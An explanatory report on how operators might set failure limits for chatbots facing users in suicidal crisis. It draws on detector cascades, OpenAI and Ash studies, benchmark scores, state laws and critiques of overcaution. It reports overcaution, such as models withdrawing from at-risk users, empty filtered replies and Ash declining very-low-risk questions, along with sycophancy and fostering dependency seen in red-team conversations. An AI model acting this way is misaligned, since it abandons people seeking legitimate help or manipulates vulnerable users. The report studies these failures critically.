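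| Out of a million users | Show signs | Don't show signs | Share who show signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,500 | 998,500 | 0.15% |
| Flagged by the first detector | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Confirmed by the second check | 1,215 | 499 | 71% |

The second check drops 135 at-risk people, but they have already received the mild response. The operator therefore needs two miss rates: 10% for offering help and 19% for contacting someone. These figures hold only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both are similar language models.

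### Graded responses in practice

*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a feature that lets adults nominate a friend or relative for ChatGPT to notify in a crisis. If automated monitoring finds a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then decides whether to send the notification, usually aiming to finish within an hour. The notification leaves out what the user wrote. OpenAI does not report how many of the automated flags the reviewers reject, which would show how accurate the monitoring is.

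More detailed evidence from real use comes from Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast detector that catches as many cases as possible and a slower language model that filters out its false alarms. A confirmed case brings up a banner with crisis resources and puts the chatbot under closer monitoring for up to five turns. The chatbot can also recognise a crisis and offer resources without the detector.

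The researchers sampled 20,000 conversations, and a language model marked 800 as possibly involving suicide or self-harm. Ash's detector had already flagged 456 of these. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and found that 80 did involve risk. The chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of those 80, and the other three concerned self-harm without suicidal intent.

Stamatis and colleagues put the failure rate at 0.38%, or three in 800. But the clinicians found no risk in 264 of the 800, so three in 536, or 0.56%, is a fairer figure if all of the detector's flags were right. On the same assumption, the failure rate would have been about 15% without the second layer. The true rate could be higher than 0.56%, because clinicians did not review conversations that both the detector and the language model had passed. The researchers did not measure false alarms, and most of them work for Ash's maker.

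Detecting risk is easier for Ash than for a bank because more of Ash's conversations involve it. If the share is 2.7%, as these figures suggest, the hypothetical detector's flags would be right about 71% of the time instead of 12%. A bank that buys a detector tested on a mental health app should expect a much larger share of its flags to be false.

### OpenAI's scores and how to read them

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the share of replies that did not break its policies, as judged by language models:

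| Test | August 2025 model | October 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis or mania | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Self-harm intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |

OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates don't reflect those in ordinary use. This probably also exaggerates the improvement. A new model that was no safer overall would still tend to score better on the old model's failures, because some of its own failures would be on different cases.

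Clinicians also reviewed more than 1,800 replies for OpenAI and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. The largest gains in automated tests were bigger, but those tests compared the new model with a different one. The clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time. A bank can hardly show that its agent fails in less than 1% of crisis replies if experts disagree on about a quarter of them. It could apply the strict limit to failures that nearly every clinician recognises, such as giving instructions for self-harm, and track disputed questions of tone separately.

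Automated graders can be too generous. The systematic review *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* includes a study in which three older language models rated replies to suicidal people as more appropriate than suicide experts did. Bentley and colleagues found high agreement, which suggests that a detailed scoring guide helps, but an operator should still have clinicians check a sample of the grades.

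A question that looks harmless can mean something different after an earlier message about wanting to die. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) covers work on risks like this, which appear only in context, and reports a 50% improvement in safe responses to suicide and self-harm cases within long conversations. For risks spread across separate conversations, the improvement was 39%. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

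A model connects separate conversations by writing short, temporary notes about earlier warning signs. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. A mistaken note could make ChatGPT treat a harmless question as a warning sign. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the notes, which suggests that such mistakes are not a common problem.

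One voice model's results show why each type of failure needs its own test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), GPT-Live-1 scored 0.96 on difficult self-harm prompts from real conversations, up from 0.89 for its predecessor. Its mental health score stayed at 0.90, and its emotional reliance score fell from 0.88 to 0.82, though the fall was not statistically significant. On artificial prompts, the emotional reliance score rose from 0.72 to 0.91. An operator that tested only with artificial prompts would have missed the possible decline.

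A new model can also be worse at responding to a crisis than the one it replaces. Anthropic found some regressions in how Claude Fable 5 discussed suicide and self-harm. The company dealt with them largely by changing its chat app's system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. A bank that builds an agent on the same model writes its own system prompt, so it might not get that fix.

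### What independent tests found

Rein and colleagues gave each of their 718 conversations its own list of criteria for a good reply. The median model satisfied 71.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the best model satisfied 88.4%. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one step towards help that the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular crisis service.

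Most of these omissions were partial. In a sample of 200 such conversations, only 5.5% contained no route to human help, which would be about 2% of all the conversations where a model recognised the crisis. The models did not do noticeably better as users came closer to acting on their thoughts. The scoring may favour thoroughness too much. The leading model's replies had a median length of 747 words, which someone in acute distress may not read.

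Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026), in *Between Help and Harm*, tested five models on 2,044 messages, about 60% of which showed no crisis. The share of harmful replies was much higher for self-harm messages than overall:

| Model | Harmful replies, all messages | Harmful replies, self-harm messages |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.47% | 2.88% |
| llama-4-scout | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| grok-4-fast | 2.79% | 17.51% |

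With a single limit of 1%, an operator would have accepted gpt-4o-mini and llama-4-scout, even though both exceeded that rate on self-harm. These are small or older models, and gpt-4o-mini graded all the replies, including its own. On a five-point scale, its scores were within one point of human experts' about 84% of the time.

The experts also disagreed about where a crisis begins. When one expert labelled a message an anxiety crisis, another labelled it "no crisis" about half the time. An operator that sets different limits for crises and ordinary chat therefore has no sharp boundary between the two.

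### When the limit changes mid-conversation

A bank customer might ask about an overdraft, mention losing a job, and then write that they see no point in going on. The lenient limit for chat applies to the first message and the strict limit to the last. The message about the job could fall under either, so the bank should switch to the strict limit early, since the mild response would do little harm.

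The agent should be slower to return to ordinary chat than to start a crisis response. Suppose the customer then asks the agent to send all their savings to their sister. The payee and the amount are correct, so the transfer gate would normally allow the payment, but the request may be part of a plan to die. The gate can adjust for that risk only if it receives the warning from earlier in the conversation.

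Long conversations are a particular problem. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT may correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide but break its safety rules many messages later. Two months later, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on a set of difficult long conversations. Ash's closer monitoring lasts at most five turns. This limit is simple to implement, but a person can remain in danger for much longer.

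A detector that reads messages without enough context can also miss a crisis. One Ash user had explained a private code in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and levels of risk. When the user later wrote only in the code, the detector did not react, but the chatbot recognised the meaning and offered crisis resources.

An operator can also switch models when the limit changes. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI had begun sending conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI said its reasoning model applied safety guidelines more consistently. According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), by October such conversations would go to GPT-5 Instant if they began on a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting, so that users got help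 more quickly.

Speed and consistency are good reasons to switch, but OpenAI's October document does not compare replies with and without routing, so the improvements OpenAI reported that month could come entirely from better training. If the detector misses 10% of crises, the users in those crises stay with the original model, so that model still has to handle a crisis acceptably.

### How mild failures add up

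Failures in ordinary chat are mostly mild but numerous. The second invented bank accepts a 2% failure rate, or 20,000 bad replies a month, because it estimates that each does 50 cents of harm on average. Suppose one in 1,000 of those replies costs a customer $1,000, for example by giving the wrong deadline for repaying a loan without a penalty. Those 20 customers would lose $20,000 in total, twice the bank's $10,000 monthly harm budget for chat.

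The bank could keep the 2% limit for questions about opening hours and make financial advice a separate action type with a stricter limit. An assistant that answers health questions should likewise treat advice about medicine doses as a separate action type with a stricter limit.

Better crisis replies do not guarantee better answers elsewhere. OpenAI's October 2025 update slightly worsened results on about 4,000 short factual questions, with the rate of made-up answers rising from 49% to 52%. The test is a poor guide to how often ChatGPT is wrong in everyday use, but the result is a good reason for operators to retest ordinary chat after an update meant for crises.

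Some harm builds up over many replies that each look acceptable. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the same share that show explicit signs of suicidal planning. Signs of this attachment appear in only 0.03% of messages. An operator that only counts failures per reply could miss this harm, so it should also measure each user's reliance over weeks or months.

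Rein and colleagues also had testers try to draw out unsafe behaviour from one model in 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each. Eighteen conversations contained at least one violation. Fifteen involved flattering or agreeing with the user to keep them engaged, and ten involved emotional dependency. The testers were trying to cause these failures, so they would be rarer among ordinary users, but a test of single replies would probably not reveal them.

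### Laws that require a crisis protocol

State lawmakers in the US introduced nearly 100 chatbot-specific bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes twelve laws on chatbots that hold ongoing conversations. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to help.

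Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require an escalation procedure for users who show repeated or severe signs. Oregon's law calls for clinical best practices when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources, and Hawaii's requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts. Tobey and colleagues don't mention a maximum miss rate or false-alarm rate in any of the laws, so a company might be able to comply without knowing how many crises its protocol misses.

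Connecticut bars companies from offering minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Read literally, this rule comes close to setting a failure limit of zero, and no amount of testing could show that a language model meets that limit.

The bank's agent would probably be exempt from most of these requirements, because every law except Hawaii's has exceptions for business chatbots or other narrow uses. Suicidal customers may still write to it. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are also lobbying to shape state rules so that some of their main products are exempt.

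### The harm of too much caution

An operator that fears contributing to a death may want its agent to say as little as possible and refer the person to a helpline. This can leave people feeling rejected. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues had 43 clinicians and trainees play the part of people at risk in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model. The model nearly always expressed empathy, but it invited the person to keep talking in only 14% of its replies. Invitations became rarer as the person revealed more risk factors.

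Judd and colleagues argue that this withdrawal could discourage people from seeking help, especially those who turned to a chatbot because they feared stigma. They also cite research showing that asking about suicide does not cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. They tested only one model and did not measure what happened to real users. Sentio had earlier compared six models in *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* and found that four rarely or never invited the person to continue the conversation. Sentio points out that ending the exchange and insisting on human help might be the more responsible choice for a system that can't keep anyone safe.

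A system may also apply its caution to the wrong people. Rein and colleagues found that one model's filter returned an empty reply in 34.2% of conversations where the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. These empty replies would have raised the model's score on a test that counts every refusal as safe.

Ash's low rate of harmful answers has a similar drawback. Ash answered directly only about 5% of the time when asked suicide-related questions that clinicians considered very low risk, while three GPT-5 models always answered directly. An indirect answer can still help, but someone writing a school essay or worrying about a friend may give up asking.

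Privacy also matters for safety, because a detector works only if people write honestly. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Suppose a stricter policy led one in ten people at risk to stop mentioning suicidal thoughts. A detector that catches 90% of the people who do mention them would then miss 19% of those at risk, up from 10%. A bank can make customers less likely to hold back by telling them in advance when a person may read their messages and whom the bank might contact.
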